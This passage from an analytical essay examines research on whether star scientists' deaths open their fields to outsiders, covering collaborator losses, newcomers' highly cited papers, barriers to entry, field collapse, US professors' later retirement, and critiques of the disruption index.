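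These percentages aren't comparable with the 8.2 per cent in the earlier study, because Si and Wang compared bereaved coauthors with one another and had no control group whose stars lived. They also chose the boundaries between their groups after looking at the data, although other boundaries gave similar results. Their formal test of whether the number of papers falls most at both extremes was inconclusive (p = 0.16). The result for high-quality work is more robust, because it held after corrections for the small number of stars and agrees with the keyword result despite a different database and measure of closeness. The two studies aren't fully independent, since their years overlap and some of the same stars may appear in both.

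Si and Wang's results may also explain the surprising result about location. Among coauthors at the star's own institution, those close in subject had no significant loss relative to the middle group, while those distant in subject had an especially large loss. Colleagues close in subject may have gained laboratory space, students or internal funds they had competed for. An average over everyone at the institution would hide the difference between the two groups.

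How often two people work together matters more in commercial invention. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used US tax and patent records to study inventors who died at 60 or younger. Eight years later, their co-inventors' citation-weighted patents were down 15 per cent. The loss was larger for pairs who had worked together intensively, and much of it was patents they would have produced together. Most of these inventors were not stars, and the typical one worked in few teams. It seems that people in a close team lose a working partner, while a star's wider circle loses a source of ideas that it often used long after the last joint paper.

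### What the field has to make up

A 5.3 per cent loss across 47 coauthors is equivalent to about two and a half of them stopping work, and the star's own future work is lost too. The loss may be more concentrated within the star's subject, since collaborators' papers in the star's field fell by 20.7 per cent in the later study of 452 deaths. The field is better off only if other people's extra work after the death more than makes up for all of this. By the same reasoning, a lead researcher who never leaves is valuable to colleagues, and anyone arguing for turnover has to consider that value as well as the risk of an entrenched mistake.

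Some of the missing papers may be no loss. If a star was wrong about something important, the coauthors closest in subject were probably the most likely to be building on the error. Some coauthors may also have published less because rivals moved into the subject and competed for the same grants and journal space, in which case the rivals' gains offset part of the coauthors' losses.

Azoulay and colleagues couldn't check this, because they followed only people who had published with the stars. They suggested that when the community around one star shrinks, another might slowly expand to take its place. They ended by describing their work as "empirical support for Max Planck's famous quip". That description goes further than their data, which show the old community shrinking but not whether anyone replaced it.

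## What 452 deaths did to the stars' fields

Azoulay and his coauthors had expected some of the dead stars' collaborators to compete to replace them, according to Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019). The collaborators published less instead, so the team wondered whether anyone else had taken up the work. Their 2019 study examined the fields of 452 stars. They estimate that after a death, scientists who had never written with the star published 8.6 per cent more papers in the field than they would have if the star had lived. Most of the increase came from outsiders, people who had published little or nothing in the field before, and the extra papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. It is much less clear whether science as a whole gained.

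### A field drawn around one yeast paper

The 452 stars died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while they were still publishing or holding grants. Unlike the study of 112 sudden deaths, this one includes people who died after a long illness. There were 229 such deaths and 185 sudden ones. The team couldn't establish the circumstances of the rest.

The team then had to decide which papers belong to a star's field. Citations and coauthorship would make poor boundaries, because a death may change who cites and works with whom. They used the tool behind PubMed's "related articles" feature instead. It compares papers by their PubMed subject keywords and by the words in their titles and abstracts. The similarity of papers a and b is

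w₁(a) × w₁(b) + w₂(a) × w₂(b) + …,

with one product for every term. A term's weight w rises with how often the paper uses it and falls with how common the term is in the whole database, in proportion to 1/√f for a term with frequency f. Multiplying two such weights gives 1/f. So if two papers use both terms equally often, sharing a term that appears in 100 papers adds a hundred times as much to their similarity as sharing one that appears in 10,000.

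One of the stars was Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. For each star, the team collected papers from the five years before death that listed the star as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. Herskowitz had 12, and the team defined a separate field around each. One, published in *Science* in 1998, traced which genes yeast switches on as it forms spores. The PubMed tool lists 152 related papers for it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin write in the study's online appendix that they removed reviews and other pieces without original results, papers published after 2006, and a few from minor journals, which left 72. Eight of these had an author who had worked with Herskowitz. A 2002 paper on a protein that controls yeast genes during spore formation has a similarity score of 94 per cent,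 while the least similar of the 72 scores 62 per cent.

Fields in this sense are very small, closer to a single research question than to a discipline such as geology. The 452 stars have 3,076 fields, about seven each. Two fields belonging to the same star share 6 per cent of their papers on average, and half of all such pairs share none.

For each of the stars' papers, the team looked for control papers from the same journal and year whose last author was another star who was still alive. The papers also had to have similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars had to be at a similar career stage. Herskowitz's yeast paper has ten such controls. One is a study of how the hepatitis C virus behaves in the body, by Alan Perelson, a biophysicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory who finished his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. The yeast paper had 514 citations and Perelson's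 had 344, which put both in the top 1 per cent of papers their age. The team used the same tool to define the field around Perelson's paper, then analysed that field as if Perelson had died in 2003.

This produced 31,142 control fields. It helps that yeast and hepatitis have little in common, because Herskowitz's death shouldn't affect research on hepatitis. The comparison depends on the two sets of fields having developed alike before the death, and they had. By the year of the death, the stars' fields contained 76 papers on average and the control fields 77, although the team hadn't matched them on size. The number of papers published each year had also followed similar paths in both sets.

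In both sets, that number peaks about two years before the death and falls afterwards. This is partly a product of the method, since most of the related papers that the PubMed tool finds were published around the same year as the original paper. The "rise" after a star's death is therefore a slower decline, like the invented field that published 45 papers when one would have expected 40.

### From a coefficient to a percentage

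The team's model for the expected number of papers in a field in a given year is

exp(β₀ + β₁ × After + β₂ × After × Died + age + year + field).

"After" is 0 through the year of the star's death, real or imaginary, and 1 from the following year on. "Died" is 1 for the fields of stars who died and 0 for control fields. β₁ measures any change after that date shared by both sets of fields, and β₂, the difference-in-differences estimate, measures the additional change where a star really died. The last three terms allow for the age of the field, the general growth of science from year to year, and permanent differences between fields.

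As in the study of coauthors, the percentage change is exp(β₂) − 1. For non-collaborators, β₂ is 0.082, so their papers rise by about 8.55 per cent, which the team rounds to 8.6. For collaborators, β₂ is −0.232, so their papers fall by 20.7 per cent.

### A small gain in papers

For everyone together, the estimate is a rise of 5.2 per cent, with a margin of error that runs from slightly below zero to 11 per cent. This may look odd next to a 20.7 per cent fall among collaborators and an 8.6 per cent rise among non-collaborators, but collaborators wrote only about 11 per cent of the papers. Weighting each change by its group's share gives

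0.11 × (−20.7) + 0.89 × 8.6 = −2.3 + 7.7 = +5.4 per cent,

which agrees well with the direct estimate.

By the same calculation, for every 100 papers expected, the field loses about two from collaborators and gains nearly eight from everyone else. The collaborators' decline therefore seems too small to have "largely offset" the newcomers' extra output, as the paper says it did.

These figures leave out a bigger loss, the star's own papers. The team excluded them so that the end of the star's publishing wouldn't distort the results, but the average star had written about 15 per cent of the papers in the field. If the star would have gone on writing one in twenty of the field's papers, the field's total output was no higher after the death than it would have been otherwise. So it is safer to say that other people roughly replaced the missing work than that the field grew.

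The fall in collaborators' papers and the rise in non-collaborators' papers both appeared only after the star's death and grew over the following ten years. NIH grants followed the same pattern, with the number of awards behind the field's papers falling by 23 per cent for collaborators and rising by 12 per cent for non-collaborators.

### A larger gain in highly cited papers

The effect on non-collaborators' papers depends heavily on how often those papers were later cited. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each paper by citations against all biomedical papers from the same year. The table shows the change in the number of papers at each rank, calculated from their reported coefficients, for all deaths and separately for sudden and anticipated ones.

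| Citation rank of the paper | All deaths | Sudden deaths | Anticipated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ranks | +9% | +3% | +14% |
| Bottom quarter | −3% | −10% | +4% |
| Second quarter | +1% | −7% | +9% |
| Third quarter | +3% | −4% | +10% |
| Top 25% to top 5% | +13% | +9% | +16% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | +26% | +28% | +24% |
| Top 1% | +38% | +36% | +40% |

The number of papers in the lower three quarters hardly changed, while the number in the top 1 per cent rose by 38 per cent, with a wide range of 17 to 61 per cent. Papers in the top 1 per cent are rare, so they make up only about a tenth of the increase. More than half of the extra papers are good but not landmarks, ranking between the top 25 and the top 5 per cent.

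The rise amounts to few papers. A typical field gets about three papers a year from non-collaborators, so an 8.6 per cent rise means one more paper every three or four years, or about two more a year across a star's seven or so fields.

Sudden deaths are the better test, for the reasons given earlier, and their results differ somewhat from the headline result. After a sudden death, the total number of papers by non-collaborators rose by only 3 per cent, and the true figure could be anywhere from a 7 per cent fall to a 13 per cent rise. The difference from anticipated deaths may be due to chance. But the number of highly cited papers rose by about the same amount however the star died. The firmest finding is therefore that newcomers' work in the field became more influential, while the evidence that they produced much more of it is weaker.

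Citation counts may slightly overstate the quality of this work. A scientist who enters from another field can draw citations from both fields, while someone who has always worked in the star's field has only one audience. The new papers could still be good, but part of their higher rank would reflect who reads them.

### New to the field, seldom new to science

The increase came from people who had done little or no work in the star's fields, not from the star's old competitors. The team measured the share of each author's earlier papers that fell within those fields. Papers by authors with no earlier work there rose by 12 per cent, and papers by those with a share of up to about 6 per cent rose by 10 per cent. Papers by authors with a larger share showed no detectable rise.

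Only about 1 per cent of the papers came from people publishing for the first time. Most of the newcomers already had a career elsewhere, unlike the new generation Planck imagined, which grows up with the new idea. Papers by scientists who later joined one of the national academies or won a prestigious Howard Hughes appointment rose by 23 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for papers by those who did neither.

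The newcomers worked on topics close to the star's but drew on different literature. The number of papers close in content to the star's own paper rose by about 10 per cent, while the number of more distant ones showed no clear change. The number of papers that cited nothing else in the field rose by 14 per cent, while the number that cited at least some of it stayed about the same. The number that didn't cite the star rose by 16 per cent, twice as much as the number that did. The increase also came mainly from papers with more recent references. In a field like Herskowitz's, an outsider's paper might still be about how yeast forms spores but rely on recent findings from a different part of biology.

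A lack of references to the field could also mean that newcomers didn't know the earlier work and might be repeating it. The high citation counts of the newcomers' papers make this less likely, since other researchers evidently found something useful in them, but don't rule it out.

Azoulay and colleagues warn that the newcomers' results need not contradict what the field already believed, even when they draw on new sources. They also found no increase among the most disruptive papers, as measured by the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. They compare the change to many small revolutions that bring new ideas forward without pushing out the old ones. The study describes nothing like geologists giving up the fixed earth, and it doesn't identify any mistaken belief that a field dropped after its star died.

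### The effect of the star's age

The effect comes mostly from stars who died relatively young. Non-collaborators' papers rose by 11 per cent (range 3 to 21) when the star was under 61, and by 1 per cent (range −7 to 9) when the star was 61 or older. These ranges overlap, so the gap might be chance. But Planck's remark is about opponents who grow old, and if elderly leaders were the main obstacle, one would expect a larger rise after the older stars' deaths.

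One possible explanation, which the team didn't test, is that a younger star's death changes its field's future more. Someone who dies at 50 might have led the field for another twenty years. Scientists interested in a 70-year-old's field could expect an opening soon anyway, and some may already have started moving in.

The stars do not seem to have fallen behind their fields, either. For the more highly cited half of the stars, the team compared each star's recent papers with other people's papers in the same field, to see whose references and keywords were newer. The rise after the death was larger in fields where the star had been ahead. Judged by references, it was 17 per cent in those fields and 12 per cent in the others, and judged by combinations of keywords, it was 18 and 10 per cent. Neither difference is conclusive, but both count against the idea that these deaths let modern ideas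 into fields led by outdated scientists.

The paper describes the most affected fields as those where the star "was presiding over an empire that was losing momentum". That description fits the fields, since the rise was twice as large in those with less recent activity, but not the stars, many of whom were using newer ideas than the people around them. Azoulay and colleagues began the abstract of a 2015 draft by answering the question in its title with "Sort of", which still seems about right for Planck's own version of the claim.

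### Other methods and other disciplines

The direction of the main result is more certain than its size. When each star's field was compared with only one control field instead of about ten, the rise among non-collaborators was 5 per cent and not statistically significant. With a looser definition that made the average field nearly six times as large, the rise was 13 per cent, although activity in those larger fields had begun to rise slightly before the death. When the team merged all of a star's fields into one, the rise was 28 per cent, more than three times the main estimate, though the paper calls the two results "quite similar".

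The team also considered whether stress from rivals already breaking into a field might have helped to kill the star. Such stress would most likely kill through heart attacks, which account for 14 per cent of the deaths. If this explained the result, leaving out those stars should have lowered the estimate, but it rose slightly, to 10 per cent.

Another weakness is that the team could identify authors only if they worked at US medical schools or had NIH funding. The team would therefore count a former coauthor in Germany, or at a drug company, as a non-collaborator. These coauthors probably published less after the star's death, as other collaborators did, so misclassifying them would tend to make the rise in non-collaborators' papers look smaller than it was.

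All of this evidence comes from the life sciences, mostly from laboratories of moderate size. Azoulay and colleagues expect other disciplines to behave differently. In particle physics, where research depends on a few very expensive machines, the people who control access to the equipment may give that access to insiders when a leader dies. In pure mathematics, where people work alone or in very small groups, newcomers may find it easier to enter even while the leader lives. It is also unclear what happens in companies, where the market influences which problems researchers work on. The team could test these ideas only indirectly, by separating out the tenth of fields that rely heavily on clinical trials, which also need large shared organisations. The rise in those fields was 9 per cent, much the same as elsewhere, but there were too few of them to be sure of the result.

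The finding that outsiders move in still rests on one set of 452 people. No one seems to have repeated the study in another discipline. The studies of immunologists and inventors followed people who had worked with someone who died, so they don't show what everyone else did. Azoulay and colleagues made their data public as *Replication data for: Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), which lets others check the calculations but adds no new deaths. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) uses the same fields to study why attention to a field collapses. It includes the stars' deaths only as a control, so it isn't an independent test.

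### Did science as a whole gain?

A newcomer who writes a paper in the star's field may have given up writing one in another field. To check, the team counted all the papers that some 45,000 non-collaborators published, in any field. Their total output rose by 0.3 per cent, effectively nothing, and their NIH grants didn't increase. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the deaths changed the direction of research but not its overall amount, and that the newcomers' papers at least partly replaced work they would have done in other fields.

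That conclusion is plausible, since researchers have limited time, but the test is weaker than it sounds. It covers only people who had published in the star's field before the death. The team left out those who entered afterwards, who account for most of the rise, because the death itself had brought them into the data. The estimate is also imprecise, as total output could have changed by anything from a fall of 11 per cent to a rise of 13 per cent. So the study doesn't directly show what the newcomers gave up, or whether the papers they would have written elsewhere were worth less than the ones they wrote.

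The case for a net gain therefore depends on the new papers being better than the ones they replaced. Their citations suggest that they may be, but nobody knows how well cited the abandoned papers would have been. The field has also lost the star, whose record suggests that further work would have been valuable. However, Azoulay and colleagues point out that stars produce their most cited papers earlier in their careers.

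A dominant leader might also be good for a field. A new field may progress faster if everyone shares the same assumptions and methods for a while, and a strong leader can help bring that about. The chance to set a field's direction may also encourage young scientists to take risks, and fewer might try if every leader lost influence as soon as they had earned it. The study can't measure either benefit, so the published paper draws no conclusion about whether society would be better off if stars left sooner.

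In the appendix, Azoulay and colleagues sound more confident, arguing that stars use their power "for longer than a benevolent social planner might prefer". Azoulay was gentler in Lab Manager's *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds*, saying that the paper doesn't conclude "that stars are bad", only that they may "overstay their welcome" once they are secure at the top. Stars' own work declines with age, which gives this some support. But the deaths of the oldest stars had almost no effect, when they should have had the largest if overstaying were the main problem.

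## Why outsiders stayed away while the star lived

Most of the scientists who moved into a dead star's field already had careers elsewhere, so they could have come sooner. Azoulay and colleagues found that hardly any of the stars held posts that would have let them block other people's grants or papers. They also found that entry rose most after the deaths of the most eminent stars, which suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to compete with them. This evidence is weaker than the evidence that newcomers arrive at all, because it comes from comparing different kinds of fields, which may differ in other ways too.

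### Few stars controlled grants or journals

Direct gatekeeping by the stars doesn't seem to explain why outsiders stayed away. In the US life sciences, NIH review panels and journal editors hold most of the power over grants and papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH panel and only three edited a journal. Excluding these stars from the analysis hardly changed the results.

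The true numbers of panel members and editors may be a little higher. About five of the 112 stars in the earlier study of sudden deaths had recently sat on a panel, which is hard to reconcile with a count of three in a larger group that probably includes most of the same people. The team also seems to have identified editors by the number of editorials they wrote. When it checked the CVs of 50 stars who had written none, it found one editor, which would imply eight or nine more in the whole sample. Even a dozen editors among 452 stars would be far too few to explain the rise in entry.

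Informal power is harder to rule out. Scientists also review manuscripts for journals they don't edit, write references and advise on appointments, and the team had no data on any of this. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* reports that Piero Anversa, who led research on repairing damaged hearts with stem cells, reviewed hundreds of papers for *Circulation Research*, more than anyone else in those years. A count of editors would miss a reviewer like him. So the team's study shows that formal posts can't explain why outsiders stayed away, but stars may still have influenced what got published.

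### Deterrence by eminence

Azoulay and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that outsiders don't want to challenge a famous scientist. Entering a new field takes time and money, and newcomers may expect the star to outcompete them, or reviewers to judge everything by the star's standards. Waiting or working on something else can then seem better, even if the star would have welcomed the competition.

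If this is right, entry should rise most after the deaths of the most eminent stars. To check, the team split the fields into halves by the star's citations and estimated the effect of a death in each half. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 per cent after the death of a highly cited star and by 4 per cent after the death of a less cited one. When the team split the fields by the star's NIH funding instead, the rises were 18 per cent for better-funded stars and 1 per cent for the rest.

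The star's share of the field's papers also seems to matter. Where that share was above average, entry rose by 13 per cent, compared with 7 per cent elsewhere. But the share of the star's own work that fell in the field made almost no difference (7 per cent against 6). This fits the idea that stars deter outsiders, since outsiders would notice that a star dominates a field whether or not the star also works on other things.

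One result in the study's online appendix fits this explanation less well. The team looked separately at the "elite within the elite", its term for members of the national academies and scientists with a Howard Hughes appointment. If eminence keeps people away, the deaths of these stars should have had an especially large effect, but entry into their fields rose by only 3 per cent. The estimate ranges from a 7 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise, so it doesn't refute the explanation, but it suggests that funding and citations measure something other than prestige.

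The star's death may have freed money or space for outsiders. When a heavily funded star dies, grants may become available to other people, although the money returns to a large national budget and needn't stay in the field. The collaborators of highly cited stars also seem to lose more output than other collaborators do, which leaves more questions for someone else to take up. On this reading, outsiders had stayed away because the field was full rather than out of fear. The study can't separate this explanation from deterrence, but deterrence better explains why the newcomers drew on different literature. People who merely filled a gap would probably have continued the work already under way.

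Azoulay and his coauthors don't believe that stars deliberately turn newcomers away, according to *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), an interview article from the American Economic Association (AEA). Scientists with different ideas stay away on their own, because a field with a star has often settled which questions to ask and how to study them, and so looks hard to break into. In Lab Manager, Azoulay adds that stars may come to dismiss "foreign" ideas "too quickly and for too long". He also points out that stars once had to fight their own way in, and he told the AEA that contributors who are blocked today will later block others.

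The paper itself is less consistent. Its section on barriers says a star's mere presence is enough to put outsiders off, while its conclusion compares fields to "scholarly guilds" to which elite scientists can regulate access. The first description is closer to the evidence, and it is also more troubling for anyone hoping to correct an entrenched mistake, because keeping leaders off grant panels, or choosing open-minded ones, wouldn't solve the problem.

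### Barriers that outlast the star

According to the AEA article, outsiders stayed away partly because of the star and partly because of the agreement that forms around one. That agreement could survive the star's death, so Azoulay and colleagues also tested whether some fields stayed closed to outsiders afterwards. They limited these tests to the more highly cited half of the stars because entry had risen mainly in those stars' fields.

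They measured each field's coherence in three ways. The first was how closely its papers resembled the star's own paper, judged by the similarity score of the 25th closest paper. The second was the share of the field's references that pointed to other papers in the same field, which averaged only 5 per cent. The third was how far its authors formed a clique, measured by the share of co-author triplets that were closed. If Ann has written papers with both Bob and Carol, the three form a triplet, and it is closed if Bob and Carol have also written together.

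The team also checked whether the star's collaborators could keep people out of the field. It counted how many had sat on NIH panels in the five years before the death and how many editorials they had written (a sign that they edited journals), and it measured their share of the field's NIH grants.

The table shows the change in non-collaborators' papers after a death, calculated from the reported coefficients. The first four rows cover all the stars, and the rest cover only the more highly cited half. The last column gives an approximate p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups didn't really differ. The calculation assumes the two groups are independent, which is only roughly true.

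| Fields split by | Low | High | p-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star's publications | +6% | +12% | 0.36 |
| Star's citations | +4% | +13% | 0.12 |
| Star's NIH funding | +1% | +18% | 0.02 |
| Star's share of the field's papers | +7% | +13% | 0.27 |
| Similarity of the field's papers | +22% | +7% | 0.03 |
| How much the field cites itself | +17% | +10% | 0.33 |
| How far its authors form a clique | +14% | +7% | 0.36 |
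| Collaborators on NIH panels | +14% | −8% | 0.04 |
| Editorials by collaborators | +16% | +9% | 0.41 |
| Collaborators' share of NIH grants | +19% | +9% | 0.21 |

All ten gaps are in the direction the team expected. Entry rose more when the star was more eminent, and less when the field was more coherent or the collaborators more powerful. Among the barriers, the largest gap is for NIH panels. Entry rose by 14 per cent where few or none of the star's collaborators had served on one, and did not rise where more had. That could mean that collaborators still keep outsiders away after the star dies. In Lab Manager, Azoulay says that when close colleagues have influence over journals and grants, it is "harder for those outsiders to make a mark".

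But the second group contains only about 9 per cent of the fields, and the true change there could be anywhere from a 23 per cent fall to an 11 per cent rise. The measure of panel service also covers the years before the death, while most of the new entry came in the ten years after it, when other people may have held those seats.

### How much the comparisons can show

Only three of the ten gaps would pass the usual test of significance. (Azoulay and colleagues say that none of the gaps in coherence is significant, but judging by their standard errors, the one for similarity of papers appears to be.) If the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, three or more such results would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. But the comparisons aren't independent. Scientists who publish more also tend to be cited more, so the first two rows partly repeat the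 same test.

The three measures of coherence have the opposite problem, because it is unclear what they have in common apart from the direction of their results. The appendix reports zero correlation between how similar a field's papers are and how much they cite each other, though one would expect similar papers to cite each other more. The clique measure is doubtful too. A single paper with three authors forms a closed triplet, so a field made up of separate laboratories that never work together could score as one big clique. Fields in which the star had trained more people actually scored as less cliquish.

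Even that direction doesn't hold for the less highly cited stars. In five of the same six tests of barriers, entry into their fields rose more where the barrier was supposedly higher. For example, entry rose by 14 per cent in fields that cited themselves more and fell by 2 per cent in the others, a gap as statistically strong as any in the table. Perhaps less eminent stars weren't keeping anyone out, so the barriers had no one to hold back. That would explain gaps close to zero, but not reversed ones. Many of these differences, in both groups of stars, seem more likely to be noise.

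Collaborators should also be better able to exclude outsiders when a star has time to prepare. A star who knows death is near could name successors and help them take over, which the paper calls "intellectual estate planning". If that worked, fewer outsiders should enter after a long illness than after a sudden death. But the rise in outsider entry was, if anything, larger after anticipated deaths.

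A more basic problem, which Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge, is that these comparisons show correlations, not causes. A star's death in a given year may be close to random, but citations and powerful collaborators aren't randomly distributed among stars. For example, highly funded stars may work on diseases that many other scientists could easily switch to. A larger pool of potential newcomers would then produce the same gap as deterrence. Splitting the sample can also separate a field from its matched control fields.

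There is moderate evidence that a star's standing kept outsiders away, and fairly good evidence that formal control by stars did not. There is only suggestive evidence that collaborators or the field's coherence keep a field closed after the star dies.

### Entry was largest in quiet fields

Outsiders also seemed to enter more when a field had been less active before the star died. The team measured activity by the share of a field's papers that had appeared in the five years before the death, which averaged about 60 per cent. Non-collaborators' papers rose by 14 per cent in fields with a lower share and by 7 per cent in fields with a higher one, but again the gap isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.2).

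The paper's phrase "losing momentum" may also be inaccurate. A field can have a low share of recent papers because it is declining, or because it is old and has many earlier papers. The stars had typically been publishing for longer in the fields with less recent activity (the correlation between recent activity and the star's years in the field is −0.49).

The age of the topic can't explain the result by itself, because the team compared these fields with equally quiet control fields whose stars were still alive. The star's death seems to have mattered more in quiet fields. Perhaps the star had been holding the field back, as the paper implies. Or perhaps outsiders enter a busy field whoever leads it, because the rewards are worth the competition, and a leader deters them only where there is less to gain. If so, mistakes would be most likely to go unnoticed in quiet fields, where few outsiders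 have a reason to look.

### Fields whose ideas don't travel

Weak ideas may survive longer in a field that outsiders avoid. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* reports a related test, which used 28,504 fields from the data on star scientists and looked at which ones suddenly lost the attention of other scientists.

They first placed biomedical papers on two maps. On one, papers are close together if they cover similar biological subjects, and on the other if their authors belong to the same circles of collaborators. For each field they then measured how far away the papers citing it were. A field cited mostly by its authors' own circle has low social diffusion, even if it is cited often. They counted a field as having collapsed if its citations fell so sharply over two years that the change ranked in the bottom 0.5 per cent of all such changes. About one field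 in six collapsed at some point.

Low social diffusion predicted collapse a year or more ahead. Going from one standard deviation above the average to one below it raised the odds of collapse by 74 per cent, with a range of 44 to 111 per cent. A field with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in a given year would then have a chance of about 1.7 per cent. Diffusion across subjects mattered less. The researchers suggest that close-knit groups share assumptions, methods and even materials, so their results often fail when other people try to repeat them. (Copies of a single researcher would be an extreme case of such a group.)

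Collapse was more likely in fields where stars had written more of the papers and where their collaborators held more of the NIH money. Azoulay and colleagues included both conditions in their measures of dominance and control. Together the studies suggest that a dominant group can discourage outsiders and attract more attention than its results deserve.

The link is still tentative, because the researchers looked at stars only in a follow-up analysis, which shows a correlation. A collapse in citations also doesn't prove that a field was wrong, since scientists may leave a question because someone has answered it. But the researchers report that collapsed fields were less likely to lead to clinical applications, which makes error or exaggeration a more likely explanation for at least some of them.

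Anversa's field is the clearest example of error. In 2002 his group published a paper supporting the existence of heart stem cells that might regenerate the organ's muscle. It gained citations very quickly, but mostly from scientists close to the group. Researchers outside Anversa's network later questioned the claims, and others couldn't reproduce the early experiments. By 2018 journals had retracted more than 30 related papers amid claims that data had been fabricated, and Anversa had to leave Harvard. The collapse also hurt scientists who had been studying heart regeneration more carefully.

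The study contrasts it with a 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy by a group that included Tasuku Honjo. Attention to that paper grew slowly at first, but its idea spread to distant groups and subjects, and Honjo shared a Nobel Prize for this line of work in 2018.

Scientists turned against Anversa's claims while he was still alive, because outsiders could test them in their own laboratories and the experiments failed. His standing didn't prevent this, but it took about sixteen years from the 2002 paper, and funders may be even slower to react. More than 80 per cent of the collapsed fields received new grants after their collapse, with a median of six by the end of 2019.

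## The end of compulsory retirement in the United States

The deaths of star scientists show what happens when leaders leave early. A change in United States law provides something close to the opposite case. From January 1994, universities could no longer make professors retire at 70, so leaders could stay longer. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans argue in *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation*, a May 2026 article in *Science*, that American scientists then turned towards older literature. Scientists do cite older work as their careers go on, but there is little sign that the 1994 change strengthened this tendency, and the article's measure of innovation is open to serious doubt.

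### How many professors stayed on

US law began to ban age discrimination at work in 1967, but at first it exempted professors. According to Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash (2023), in *Why Has Science Become an Old Man’s Game?*, amendments raised the compulsory retirement age in universities to 70 in 1982 and abolished it from January 1994. (The University of Chicago's account of the *Science* study credits a Supreme Court ruling, but the change came from legislation.)

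The old rule had left many professors unaffected. Only half of those employed at 65 still had their jobs at 69, both before and after the change. Some universities had never had a compulsory retirement age, and others made exceptions for individuals. The clearest effect of abolishing the rule was that a spike in retirements at 70 and 71 disappeared.

American professors did get older, but two of three estimates attribute most of the change to causes other than later retirement. The average age of chemistry professors rose from 39 in 1960 to 53 in 2010. Universities hired three people for every one who retired in the 1960s, and Fons-Rosen and his coauthors attribute half of the rise in age to the slower hiring that followed. Adding later retirement brings the explained share to nearly 80 per cent, which suggests that later retirement accounts for about 30 per cent. *Late retirement, early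 careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors* (Ghaffarzadegan and Xu, 2018) attributes more than half of the aging to later retirement and estimates that it cut hiring by about 20 per cent. A study of the whole scientific workforce, quoted by Nintil, attributes only 8 per cent of the aging to later retirement.

These estimates cover different groups and years, so they needn't agree. But even by the highest estimate, other causes account for a lot of the ageing, so we can't treat everything that happened in the older American workforce after 1994 as an effect of the new rule.

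### More combinations, fewer replacements

The *Science* study covers 12.5 million scientists who published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020. It measures academic age as years since first publication and distinguishes two kinds of creativity. A novel paper links ideas that nobody had connected before, as measured by unusual combinations of references. A disruptive paper replaces established ideas, as measured by the disruption index.

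Scientists' papers became more novel and less disruptive over their careers. Among 64,385 people with careers of at least forty years, the chance of writing a paper in the top tenth for disruption fell sharply with academic age in every field. Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers* reports that the least innovative biomedical researchers tend to drop out, so simply comparing young and old researchers would overstate how innovative people remain with age. In The Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*, the biomedical engineer Park Jonghwa suggests the opposite, that the most disruptive people may leave academia early. Neither effect can explain changes among the scientists with long careers, because the comparison follows the same people throughout, though people who stay for forty years may not be typical.

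The average age of the papers a scientist cites also rises by about one month with each year of their career. An earlier version of the study, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans), found a rise from eight to twelve years over a forty-year career. Mathematicians cited the oldest work, about thirteen years old on average, and computer scientists the newest, at seven. References aged faster for scientists who published their most cited paper in the first five years of their career. The paper a scientist cites most often typically appeared two years before their own first publication, according to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site.

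Older scientists seem to pass these preferences on. The team compared preprints with their published versions and found that reviewers push authors towards older references. Evans goes further, saying that older scientists "are largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". The best support for this is in the earlier version, where the share of papers with a critical citation grew by roughly 15 per cent over a thirty-year career, and the criticism fell disproportionately on younger authors. But the team counted every citation that compared or contrasted two pieces of work as critical, even if a professor was only noting that a younger colleague had obtained a different result.

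### What the disruption index counts

The claim that older scientists replace fewer ideas depends on the disruption index. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) gives the formula as

D = (I − J) / (I + J + K).

I is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, J is the number that cite both, and K is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 to 1.

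Suppose that 60 later papers cite a paper alone, 20 cite it together with something from its reference list, and 40 cite only the references. Its score is (60 − 20) / 120 = 0.33. That looks reasonable, since most of the papers that cite it no longer cite its predecessors. Another paper's score might be based on only three later papers. If two cite it alone and one cites it with a reference, it scores (2 − 1) / 3, which is also 0.33. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) give this second example in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, a detailed critique of the *Science* study, and remark that nobody would call such a paper a major breakthrough.

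The index works better on famous papers. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) reports a survey in which scientists named papers that had either disrupted or consolidated their fields. The disruptive papers averaged 0.21, in the top 1 per cent, and the consolidating papers averaged −0.011, in the bottom 13 per cent. But respondents presumably named well-known papers. According to Deng, Gu and colleagues, in *The critical role of persistent disruption in advancing science*, papers with very high scores are often not milestones, and some receive very few citations. A study of 12.5 million careers covers mostly ordinary papers, for which the index is least reliable.

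Larrègue and Gingras object to inferring innovation from citations. Scientists cite for many reasons, including to persuade, so a change in whom they cite does not establish a change in innovation. The *Science* team says in its supplement that the index captures Kuhn's changes of framework. Larrègue and Gingras reply that it captures a "bibliographic shift", and cite research finding that most breakthroughs answer an existing question using current literature, as normal science does.

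They also doubt that a given pattern of references means the same thing in every discipline. Sociologists still cite Karl Marx and Émile Durkheim heavily, for example, but that doesn't prove that sociology has stopped changing.

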